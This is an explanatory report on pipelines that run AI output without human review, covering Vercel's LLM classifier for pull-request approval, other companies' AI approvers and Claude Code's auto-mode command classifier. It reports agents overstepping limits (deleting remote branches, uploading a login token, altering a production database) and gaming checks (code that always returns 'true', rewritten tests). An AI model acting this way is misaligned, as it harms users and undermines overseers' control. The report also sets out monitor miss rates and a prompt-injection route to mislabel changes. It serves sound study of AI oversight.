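# Automated pipelines that execute AI output with no human in between

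## From recommending an action to carrying it out

Many AI systems produce *advisory output*, such as a recommendation, a piece of code, a design or a risk score, which changes nothing until a person or program acts on it. For a long time a person did this, but now another program often does. Software can merge code that a language model wrote, rebuild servers from a text file, run a chemistry protocol on robots or send an order to a stock exchange without a person looking at the output first.

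In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished a "tool" from an "agent" in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His text, which a forum reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, treats each as a program with two steps. A tool first calculates which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. It then reports A, what would probably happen along the way, and which other actions score well. An agent makes the same calculation and then executes A. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, pick another route or ignore the advice.

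He had sketched the program a year earlier in an exchange of emails with the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Simplified, the sketch in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) runs like this:

```
for each possible action:
    predict its outcome from the data
    score the outcome
    if the score beats the best so far, keep this action
report(best action)
```

Replacing `report` with `execute` in the last line turns the tool into an agent. The loop above it doesn't change, and the predictions don't have to improve. Karnofsky drew the hopeful conclusion that programmers can choose to build the tool wherever they can separate calculating from executing, which he thought was possible in nearly all modern software. But the separation is just as helpful to anyone who wants the agent, because someone else can add the `execute` line years later without understanding the code that does the calculating.

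Tallinn pressed Karnofsky on this point. He described the addition as a "trivial" master program that repeatedly queries the predictor and carries out its answers, and asked whether Karnofsky agreed. "Probably though not definitely," Karnofsky replied, because a program that can only send packets of data might accomplish less than an able-bodied human with plenty of money. He had also remarked that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you hook the car up to it, which he considered neither easy nor tempting. Both reservations concern the equipment that receives the output, and they mostly do not apply where that equipment already takes commands from software, as a code repository or a stock exchange does.

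Developers who build on a language model now routinely write the code that carries out its output. According to Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, when Claude calls a developer's tool, it only produces text containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. The developer's application extracts these, runs the operation (a database query, a web request, a change to a file) and sends back the output for Claude to use in its next response. Anthropic also offers a "tool runner" that executes the calls automatically, so developers can skip writing even that code. Tallinn seems to have been right that going from recommending an action to carrying it out takes little work, though his critics went on to dispute how safe a tool would be in the first place.

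### The parts of a pipeline

Advice like "Your checkout page is slow, try a shorter timeout" is too vague for a program to execute, because a person still has to work out which file to change and what number to use. If the model writes the changed file itself, its output is an *artifact*, meaning advisory output that a machine can run without a person translating it. The *pipeline* is the chain of software that takes the artifact from the system that produced it through to execution, and the *executor* is the component that runs it.

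A pipeline may have a *gate*, a check that determines whether the artifact goes any further. A gate can be a person reading the change or a program running tests. Even an accurate warning in a log is not a gate if the pipeline continues regardless of it.

In a *closed loop*, the results of execution return to the system that produces the next artifact, even if a person takes part in some of the steps. Chemists use the term more strictly. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) reserve it for laboratories where no human intervenes to run the experiment, reset the equipment, analyse the data or choose what to try next.

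### One line in a configuration file

In an invented example, one line in an online shop's text settings file sets the checkout page to wait up to 30 seconds for the bank to confirm a payment. Customers complain that checkout is slow. A language model reads the logs from a quiet week and proposes changing the 30 to a 3. On busy evenings the bank takes five or six seconds to answer, so with the new setting the checkout page would reject good payments.

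If an engineer applies the suggestion by hand, she has to find the file, type the number and restart the shop. This is slow, but it gives her time to remember what happened last December. If a colleague calls her away before she finishes, the old value stays.

Suppose the model now writes the changed file, and a screen shows the engineer the old line, the new line and an "approve" button. When she clicks it, a deployment service installs the file and restarts the shop. She contributes only her judgement, which depends on what she reads. A single changed number is easy to read, but most changes are longer. Stuart Armstrong, replying to Karnofsky in *Tools versus agents*, pointed out that an efficient plan will probably be a sequence of commands to type, so whoever judges it depends on a summary. Gwern Branwen adds in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that the more people trust such a system,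 the less they check its answers. An engineer who has approved two hundred good changes in a row is unlikely to study the next one closely. Still, the service installs nothing until she approves it.

In the final case, nobody has to press a button before the file is installed. A test program checks that the file has no syntax errors, that the timeout is a positive number, and that a trial purchase succeeds against a simulated bank, which answers in one second. The file passes, and the deployment service installs it on a Friday afternoon. By evening the shop is turning away paying customers because the real bank takes longer to answer than the timeout allows.

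The model produced the same digit each time, but the effect of human inaction changed. If a person has to copy the digit or click to apply it, the old setting stays in place until they do. An unattended pipeline applies the new setting unless someone notices a problem and steps in.

Feeding results back to the model can make matters worse. Suppose the pipeline reports average checkout time as the measure of success. A payment that fails after three seconds finishes sooner than one that succeeds after six, so the average improves, and the model might well suggest a two-second limit next.

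Even in the unattended version, people wrote the tests, gave the deployment service its credentials and judged that changes to timeouts did not need a reviewer. They approved a class of changes in advance, without seeing this one. Karnofsky similarly suggested that an AI's proposals for collecting data might skip particular steps of human review once those steps had proved to work as intended. That policy is sensible if later proposals resemble the earlier ones, but in this case conditions on the busy Friday differed from those in the quiet week.

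*Closed-Loop Controlled Fluid Administration Systems*, a 2022 review of machines that regulate how much fluid a patient receives, describes similar arrangements in medicine. Some controllers calculate an adjustment for a clinician to make by hand, while others have all the necessary hardware but wait for the clinician's approval. An engineer can make the first kind fully autonomous by connecting the missing sensor or actuator, and the second by removing the approval step. The review also cautions that more automation does not necessarily mean a more sophisticated system. This matches the shop's experience, since its unattended pipeline was no more sophisticated than the one with a button.

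### Code, servers, laboratories and markets

Four areas already have executors that accept artifacts directly.

The first is code merging. On GitHub, a site where software teams keep their code, a contributor proposes a change by submitting a *pull request*, and merging it makes the change part of the shared code. GitHub's *Pull request auto-merge is now generally available* (2021) introduced a setting that performs the merge automatically, and advertised it as a way to avoid waiting for slow tests just to click a button. According to GitHub's documentation page *Automatically merging a pull request*, the merge happens once all required reviews and status checks pass. The team chooses these requirements, and if it requires tests but no review by a colleague, perhaps nobody looks at the change. Only people with write permission can turn auto-merge on, and GitHub turns it off if someone without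 that permission pushes new changes to the branch. Merging does not by itself run the code, but many teams have a deployment service that installs whatever arrives in the main branch.

Server administrators increasingly work the same way. With *infrastructure as code*, they describe servers, networks and databases in text files, and a program such as HashiCorp's Terraform creates, changes or deletes the real ones to match. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* explains that the command normally draws up a plan, prompts the user to approve it and then performs the operations. The option `-auto-approve` skips the prompt, even when the plan deletes things. Passing a saved plan file also skips it, because Terraform treats passing the file as approval, and a script can do that too. HashiCorp advises people who automate this to review the proposed changes first. If a different option is used to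 disable all interactive prompts, Terraform treats the plan as not approved and the operation fails.

A *cloud laboratory* is an automated laboratory whose instruments people operate remotely through software. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (Fox and Martens, 2026) describes how users submit experiments as code and receive data without visiting the laboratory. The paper ranks laboratories from Level 0, where humans perform every step, to Level 5, which it calls aspirational. Cloud operation is Level 3, where people still direct the experimental strategy. At Level 4, the platform chooses and runs successive experiments while people oversee the goals and safety.

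A scientist can be present in a laboratory without checking the algorithm's decisions. In what Volk and Abolhasani call a piecewise system, a scientist carries the algorithm's chosen conditions to the machine and can filter out erroneous ones on the way. In their semi-closed-loop systems, the algorithm communicates directly with the equipment, and the scientist may only have to take a measurement or reset the apparatus between runs. The experiment cannot continue without her, but her role does not include deciding whether it should. Without her, the laboratory would lose practical skill rather than judgement. Fox and Martens note that clogs, precipitates and contamination can defeat autonomous platforms, although experienced technicians deal with them routinely.

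Order routing is the oldest of the four areas. An *order router* is software that splits trading orders and sends them to exchanges. High-frequency trading was already a stock example of machines acting on their own when readers discussed Karnofsky's critique, years before GitHub offered auto-merge. Trading firms remove the human to gain speed. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that if a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each trading decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the overall speed, because the human half remains. A competitor without the overseer doesn't face this limit. The same limit applies when a programmer has to click "merge", though each millisecond of delay costs less money.

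Order routers have mostly used conventional algorithms, in which programmers wrote the rules. Their failures are therefore good evidence of how quickly an unattended pipeline can do damage, which checks catch a mistake, and how long people take to work out how to stop it. They are much weaker evidence about language models, which may make different kinds of mistakes, and at a different rate.

### Four questions for every case

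A rejected payment, a deleted database and a runaway stock order look very different from one another. To compare such cases, one can put the same questions to each:

1. What did the system produce?
2. Which gate stood before execution?
3. What was the executor able to do?
4. Who could stop it?

For the shop, the answer to the first question is one changed number in an otherwise valid file. This precision matters because people are quick to blame "the AI" when the model proposed a reasonable change and a script applied it to the wrong machine, or to blame the script when the model proposed a bad change.

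The gate was a set of tests, and it worked as its programmers intended. They had tested for a malformed file and a failed purchase, but had never simulated a busy evening at the bank. We therefore need to know what a gate could have caught, as well as whether it existed.

The third question is what the executor has permission to do. A deployment service that can edit settings and restart the shop can lose an evening's sales. If it also has the password to the customer database, the same kind of mistake could do far more damage, even with the same model. Karnofsky's doubt about how much a master program could accomplish becomes a practical question here, because whoever configures the executor decides that.

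The shop's engineer could stop the damage in a minute by restoring the old file, but first she would have to hear about the refused payments, connect them with a change she had never seen, and have the authority to override the pipeline on a Friday night. Her response and the executor's permissions largely determine how far the damage spreads and whether anyone can undo it.

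## Vercel's repository, where an AI approves most code changes

GitHub's *branch protection* lets software teams set rules that a pull request must satisfy before anyone can merge it into their main branch. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes about a dozen such rules, and two matter most here. A team can require a number of approving reviews, either from anyone with write permission or from a *code owner*, the person or group responsible for particular files. It can also require status checks, which are results that other programs report to GitHub. These often come from automated tests, which run the new code and compare what it does with what the programmers expected.

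By default, administrators can bypass these gates. A skipped check counts as passed, and any person or program with write permission can report a pass unless the team specifies which app must report it. GitHub counts approvals but doesn't measure how carefully the reviewer read the code. If a program supplies the approval and auto-merge is on, a change can be merged without anyone looking at it.

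Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, published in April 2026, describes such a pipeline (a "PR" is a pull request, and a monorepo is one repository that holds several products). Vercel hosts websites and sells tools to the developers who build them. Its largest repository contains its marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow, dashboards and internal tools, and receives over 400 pull requests a week. Until recently a person had to approve every one, and a change took an average of 29 hours to merge after its author marked it ready. That average has since fallen to 10.9 hours.

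Vercel's engineers found that 52% of the old approvals had no comment and 18% came in under five minutes. They concluded that mandatory review was already "theater". That conclusion goes a bit beyond the figures, because a reviewer who reads good code carefully may also have nothing to say.

### A classifier with two possible answers

In place of the human approval, Vercel uses a classifier built on Google's Gemini model. The classifier reads each pull request's title, description and diff (the lines added and removed) and labels it HIGH or LOW. HIGH is for changes to authentication, payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure. LOW is for styling and other interface changes, tests, documentation, new features that are still switched off, and refactors, which rearrange code without changing what it does. The model must answer in a fixed order, starting with quotations from the diff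 and ending with the label, so that it produces its evidence before it chooses a label. Each assessment costs about five cents.

If the label is LOW, a program called Vercel Agent submits an approval that satisfies branch protection, and the change can merge without a human reviewer. If the label is HIGH, the agent posts a warning and the change waits for a person.

Two fixed rules override the model. A pull request that touches 100 or more files is always rated HIGH, and changes to files with a designated code owner always need human review. These rules are ordinary code, so a badly worded prompt cannot weaken them, but the second depends on people keeping the list of protected files up to date.

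The classifier sorts changes by type and does not check whether they are correct. For example, it could correctly classify a change as a refactor but miss that the change reverses a condition. Vercel doesn't describe a separate step in which an AI looks for bugs before approval. It also says little about the repository's automated tests, which may be the only check that can stop a mistake in a LOW change from reaching the live site.

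Vercel says it tuned the classifier to err towards HIGH, since a false HIGH causes one unnecessary review and a false LOW ships risky code. But the model answers LOW if it finds no evidence of risk in the diff, so this caution applies only to risks it detects in the changed lines. A change goes to a person if the model crashes or returns an invalid answer, but it ships without human review if the model overlooks the risk.

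According to Vercel, the classifier labels 93% of data-integrity changes and 92% of security changes HIGH, compared with 0.2% of styling changes and 0.4% of documentation changes. So it rarely flags harmless changes, but it labels about 7% of data-integrity changes and 8% of security changes LOW. Vercel doesn't say how many changes these percentages are based on, or how many of the mislabelled changes the fixed rules would have stopped.

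The classifier has no tools, so it cannot run code, open files or call other services, and the surrounding program can respond to its output in only two ways. Vercel therefore argues that even a fully compromised model could do no serious harm, and that at worst one low-risk pull request would be approved automatically. This seems to understate the risk, because someone who planted instructions in a pull request would presumably want the model to label a high-risk change low-risk.

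The classifier is about as pure a tool, in Karnofsky's sense, as one could build, yet its one-word report decides whether new code reaches the public. With its own tools removed, the model can affect the world only by approving production code.

### Three phases and the rules for stopping

Vercel introduced the system in phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every pull request, but the label appeared only as an informational note on GitHub. Engineers compared the labels with their own assessments and spent about three weeks rewriting the prompt until it met their accuracy targets. In the second phase, Vercel Agent posted each label and its rationale as a comment, with a link for reporting mistakes. When a reported mistake was confirmed, Vercel added the pull request to the cases it uses to test the classifier. Automatic approval began in the third phase. Low-risk changes no longer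 needed human review, though their authors could still request it. In the first week, 61% of low-risk changes had no human review.

Before starting, the company had also written down three conditions, any of which would end the experiment. The first was that engineers later *reverted* more than 5.1% of changes, three times the normal rate of 1.7%. Reverting a change means merging a second one to undo it. The second was more than 7.2 *rollbacks* a week, in which engineers return the live site to an earlier version. The third was that the team turned against the system.

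Setting such rules in advance is good practice because it makes a bad result harder to explain away. The revert threshold was loose, however. The normal rate of 1.7% covered all changes, including risky ones, while low-risk changes that a person had reviewed turned out to have a revert rate of about 0.4%. Unreviewed changes could have been reverted at more than ten times that rate without ending the experiment.

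### What 671 unreviewed changes can show

Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review and two of the 513 that a person reviewed. Vercel takes this to mean that skipping review made no measurable difference.

Only two of the 1,184 changes were reverted, too few to compare the groups reliably. If review had no effect and the reverts fell at random, both would land in the reviewed group about 19% of the time, which is also the p-value from Fisher's exact test, a standard test for counts this small. The data therefore don't show that unreviewed changes are safer, and they are nearly as weak as evidence that the two groups are equally safe. Vercel calculates a 95% upper bound of 0.6% on the revert rate for unreviewed changes, below its safety limit of 1%. But 58% of 400 weekly pull requests is 232, and at that volume a 0.6% revert rate would still mean more than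 one revert a week.

Vercel also did not assign changes to the two groups at random. Review of LOW changes was voluntary, and authors decided which ones to send to a colleague. They were probably more likely to ask for a second opinion on changes that worried them. If so, the reviewed group contained the harder changes, and a similar revert rate in both groups could mean that review was catching faults. But 70% of these voluntary reviews contained no comments, so the comparison is mostly between silent approval and no approval. It is weak evidence of what a careful reader would have found.

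The headline figure of 58% doesn't quite match the experiment's results. The 513 reviewed changes were 43% of the low-risk total, so only 57% of low-risk changes skipped review during the experiment. The share of all changes that skipped review must have been lower still, unless every change was low-risk. Vercel doesn't explain the discrepancy, but the 58% presumably describes a later period, in which fewer authors asked for a review, or a different way of counting.

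Reverts are an imperfect measure of faults because nobody reverts a fault that nobody has noticed, and engineers often repair small faults with another change instead. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of pull requests by coding agents, compares the number of these follow-up fixes with the number on human work. It cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but that the modifications are more often corrections. A revert count would miss most of these corrections.

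Vercel also does not say what share of the 671 changes an AI had written, though it presents the experiment as a way of merging agent-generated code safely. If people wrote most of them, the result is better evidence about small human changes than about AI code. Vercel sells the agent that did the approving, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the experiment.

One rollback during the experiment followed an actual incident, caused by a change to the software that redirects visitors from one address to another. The classifier had labelled the change HIGH, and a person reviewed, approved and merged it. In Vercel's account, the classifier caught the dangerous change and the human let it through. That is fair about the human, and it shows that human review can fail even when a change carries a warning. But it gives the classifier a bit too much credit, since the classifier had identified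 a risky category of change and not the fault itself.

The better argument for Vercel's system may be its effect on the changes that people still review. If reviewers have a fixed amount of attention, using less of it on colours and spelling leaves more for riskier changes. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from nearly 25 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%, though the agent's warning comments may have prompted some of these. Rubber-stamping of high-risk changes barely fell, from 12.4% to 11.9%.

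Vercel reports one side effect as good news. The busiest time for merging moved from early afternoon to between six and ten in the evening, and weekend merges increased, because authors no longer had to wait for a colleague to be online. This also means that more changes go live when fewer colleagues are around to notice a problem, the same difficulty the invented shop had on its Friday evening.

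### How many changes merge without a human reviewer

Public data on GitHub give some idea of how common this is elsewhere. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), an index of coding agents that is still under development, covers agents' merged pull requests in repositories that belong to an organisation or have at least ten stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. In a sample of 268 from 16 July to 14 August 2026, 54.5% had no human reviewer. People reviewed 79.5% of the changes from GitHub Copilot but only 32% of those from OpenAI's Codex. An earlier edition, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), found no human reviewer for 44.3% of 230 changes in May and early June. Some of the increase may be because the later edition added ZCode, an agent whose changes people rarely review.

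A person may still have read a change counted as having "no human reviewer." Amplifying counts only people who file a review on GitHub and are not the author, so it misses a developer who reads her agent's code and merges it herself. Amplifying interprets a low review rate as a sign that agents merge their own work, but Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, found little of that. They could attribute the approval to an agent in only 54 pull requests, 0.24% of those merged, and in 33 of the 54 a person had finished reviewing before a bot performed the merge. A change with no human reviewer therefore usually lacks only a second person's review, and an arrangement like Vercel's was probably still rare in the repositories they studied.

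Other counts vary so much that the choice of repositories must explain much of the difference. Duma and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 71% of agents' pull requests were reviewed, but 58% of those were reviewed only by other agents, so about 30% of all the pull requests had a human reviewer. They caution that maintainers can inspect a change without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged changes written by a person and an AI together received no outside review or comment.

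In the repositories of prominent AI developers, by contrast, people reviewed roughly 80% of changes with no detectable AI use, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap. The exception was a group of 42 accounts that use automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, for which the human review rate fell below 30%.

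Other evidence suggests that merging agents' code without any review is becoming less common. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 34% of the repositories that received agents' pull requests in May 2025 merged all of them without review, but by February 2026 only 13% did. Among projects that skip some reviews, 69% of agents' test changes and 25% of their bug fixes went unreviewed, while the share for human changes hardly varied by type. Many maintainers seem to have arrived informally at the same policy as Vercel, reserving their review for changes that could cause harm.

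### Companies that publish their results

At least four other software companies have described systems in which an AI approves code changes, though their approval checks differ. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that over 19% of pull requests in its two main codebases are approved automatically with no human reviewer. Several AI sub-agents each examine one aspect of a change, such as whether the code does what its description claims, and the system refuses large changes. In the first four weeks of wider use, 497 pull requests that an AI wrote and an AI approved reached production. Merged code at Intercom reaches customers in 12 minutes on average, so people have little time to stop a change after it is merged.

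Intercom's reviewer checks how a change affects the rest of the code. In a trial on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line edit to page text. The engineers assumed the flag was a mistake until they found that the new wording contradicted a validation rule elsewhere. A classifier that reads only the diff and defaults to LOW would very likely have approved the edit, because nothing in the changed line looked risky.

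In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates describes a similar system at Customer.io, whose software sends messages for businesses. An AI approves over 60% of pull requests there, and the median time to merge these has fallen from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Bates reports no production incidents from the first 500 AI-approved pull requests. At Assembled, which sells customer-support software, automatic approvals made up 43% of merges in the three weeks after the full launch. In *Code review bottlenecks*, Wang (2026) explains that two models from different companies review each change separately and a third AI process applies the approval policy. Each attempt costs $3.57, about 66 times as much as Vercel's label.

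All of these results come from the companies themselves, and the measures of quality are limited. Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, against 5.39% of human-written ones. But over 93% of its pull requests are now agent-driven, and the few that people still write may well be the difficult ones. The comparison also covers all AI-written code, not just the code that an AI approved. At Assembled, reverts held steady at 0.8% and weekly bug reports fell by 27%, but Wang warns that the period is too short to be conclusive and that this was not a randomised trial.

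He also noticed that engineers began shaping their pull requests to suit the approval policy. This has mostly been for the better, since the changes are smaller and come with more evidence of testing. But it also means that after a few months, an automatic gate is handling different kinds of changes from those its designers tested it on. Wang writes that if the policy is too loose, people will send work that way because it won't be checked closely.

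At a fourth company, Ona, an AI can approve changes, but a person always clicks the merge button. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) lists six conditions for the AI's approval. For example, the change must be under 1,000 lines and must not touch databases, infrastructure or authentication. The wait for a first approval fell from a median of 2 hours 49 minutes to under 4 minutes, and the number of merged changes tripled. Stark gives no figures for faults.

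At Ona, a change ships only if a person clicks to merge it. But that person usually seems to be the one who wrote the change and merges it at once, while the work is still fresh, so the click doesn't add a second opinion. Stark found that the company got its speed "without auto-merge", which suggests that the approval had been the real obstacle and that the click is close to a formality.

The companies disagree about what auditors need. Firms that sell software to other businesses commonly undergo a SOC 2 audit, which covers, among other things, how they control changes to their systems. Ona treats a person's merging of the code as the approval that satisfies this audit. Vercel maintains that the rules require a consistent, documented process, but not specifically a colleague's review. Intercom consulted its auditors before expanding its system. If Vercel's interpretation prevails, compliance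 won't require a person in the pipeline.

### A ban on human review, and a checkbox

StrongDM, a security company, goes much further than any of these. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) sets out rules for its AI team that forbid humans to write or review the code. People write specifications and scenarios, and agents keep working until the software satisfies them.

The team soon found that ordinary tests were a poor substitute for a person reading the code. An agent could pass a narrow test by writing code that always returned "true", and it could rewrite any test stored alongside the code. McCarthy's team therefore often keeps its scenarios outside the codebase. It also built imitations of the outside services its software depends on, such as Slack and Google Drive, and runs thousands of scenarios an hour against them. A language model then estimates the fraction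 of runs that would satisfy the user. This is a serious attempt to replace what a reviewer does, but a model again makes the final judgment, and McCarthy publishes no fault rates to assess it by. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) also objects that the arrangement upends the usual way of assigning responsibility for what software does, and that regulators are unprepared for it.

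Teams that want a milder version no longer have to build it themselves. Greptile, which sells an AI code reviewer, lets customers turn on automatic approval and set the highest risk level it may approve, though critical changes are always excluded. On 1 September 2026, GitHub began a public preview of a similar feature. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), Copilot's approval can count towards the number that branch protection requires. The feature is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files. Vercel spent three weeks adjusting its prompt before its classifier approved anything, but a GitHub administrator can now skip that stage.

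### More code than reviewers can read

Vercel, Intercom, Assembled and Ona all complain that AI tools produce changes faster than colleagues can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

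Over the same period, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level and the number of human reviewers to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Late in the period, the company began approving some changes automatically.

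Bodkin and colleagues see similar pressure in open-source AI projects. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024, while human comments per thousand lines fell by about half. Part of that fall could be harmless, since longer changes with more boilerplate might need fewer comments per line.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the revert rate stayed flat, and code authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers treat this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because these measures miss incidents, undetected defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They also keep the company anonymous. It could be one of the companies that have published their own results, so its flat revert rate should not count as independent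 confirmation of those companies' results.

In their data, the share of pull requests on which a person commented fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer commented on about three a month throughout, so the extra reviewing went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled.

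## Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier replaces the approval prompt

An approval on GitHub applies to a finished change. A coding agent also runs commands while it works, and these can delete files or alter a live database before anyone has opened a pull request. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, used to ask the user for approval by default before every file write and every Bash command. Bash is a program that carries out typed instructions.

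Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of the approval prompts, and by August Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that let some Bash commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules were broad enough to permit practically anything.

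Anthropic's internal incident log records that Claude deleted branches on a remote server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the model was trying to help but took actions the user hadn't intended.

In auto mode, which Anthropic released as a preview in March 2026, a classifier handles approvals. Auto mode became the default on the company's individual and Team plans in August. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, though scripted runs and a configuration for health data still started in manual mode.

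### How the classifier decides

Claude Code generally lets the agent read and search files without consulting the classifier. The agent can generally also edit files inside the project this way, because version control makes those edits easy to review. Most other actions, including most shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, a separate model that approves or blocks them.

The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, it processes the same input again, reasoning step by step, and may reverse the decision. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic wants it to judge what the agent does, not how the agent justifies it.

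The classifier has more than twenty default rules for what to block, including irreversible destruction, sending data outside the organisation and interfering with shared systems. It then checks for exceptions and whether the user authorised the action. If a user types "clean up old branches" and the agent prepares to delete every branch on the remote server that matches a pattern, the classifier should block the deletion, because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only local branches. Anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Vercel's classifier has the opposite default and returns LOW when it finds no evidence of risk.

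When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual prompts return.

Anthropic has revised the rules since March. The classifier now never approves certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. Anthropic's documentation says that the classifier blocks Claude by default from merging a pull request that no human has approved, and from approving its own. In March the default rules also blocked pushing code straight to the main branch. The current rules allow it in the repository where the user is working, so a team that wants those pushes reviewed has to require review through branch protection.

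### Reported error rates

Anthropic tested the March version on three sets of commands:

| Test set | Commands | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real commands from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Harmless command blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions | 52 | Dangerous command allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Dangerous command allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

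The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous commands through. Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which it calls "the honest number", amounts to about nine misses out of 52. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only dangerous actions that somebody noticed, either when an employee refused them or when they were flagged afterwards. The classifier might do better or worse on dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

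Anthropic considers auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping the prompts but "arguably a regression" for people who check every command carefully.

### A hundred dangerous commands

The following example compares the classifier with a person who approves nearly everything. It rests on these assumptions:

- 10,000 commands need a decision, and 100 of them are dangerous. Both numbers are invented.
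- The classifier misses 17% of dangerous commands and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's tests.
- The person approves 97% of all commands, the average Anthropic reports.
- All dangerous commands do equal harm.

The classifier lets 17 dangerous commands through and blocks about 40 harmless ones. The person refuses 300 commands, but her approval rate doesn't reveal which ones. She would let through 97 of the 100 dangerous commands if she refused at random, but might let none through if she read carefully. Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users are clicking reflexively. They may well be, but careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was harmless.

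In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

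| Who decides | Assumed share of dangerous commands caught | Expected misses out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, rate from the 52 real cases | 83% | 17 |
| Classifier, rate from the tester experiment | 89% | 11 |
| Person who refuses 3% at random | 3% | 97 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 86 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 95 |
| Careful reviewer (invented) | 95% | 5 |

On these figures, a person has to catch more than 83% of dangerous commands to beat the classifier. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed, so keeping them as a second check would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 of the 1,053.

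However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they risked no loss and had little idea what a command might destroy. A developer with her own database at risk would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and choosing clearly dangerous commands for the test probably favored the classifier.

Anthropic's data from real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But a model graded the harm, and Anthropic doesn't report assigning users to the modes at random.

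### What a person can add

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. The user knows what she meant, and she may also know things the command doesn't show, such as that a database with "test" in its name holds real orders. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that they stepped in mostly to correct misunderstood tasks rather than to stop risky actions. A reviewer may therefore help more by knowing the task's purpose than by spotting dangerous commands.

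A prompt also makes the agent wait. Supervision is weaker without that pause. The owner of DataTalks.Club, a site for data courses, was watching but did not intervene when an agent deleted the site's infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes major agent platforms as converging on a design in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision.

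How often users refuse seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of Claude's plans. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted, and one plan can cover dozens of commands. Some of the rejected plans are presumably just requests for a better plan, so the difference doesn't show that users are 13 times as vigilant when reviewing plans.

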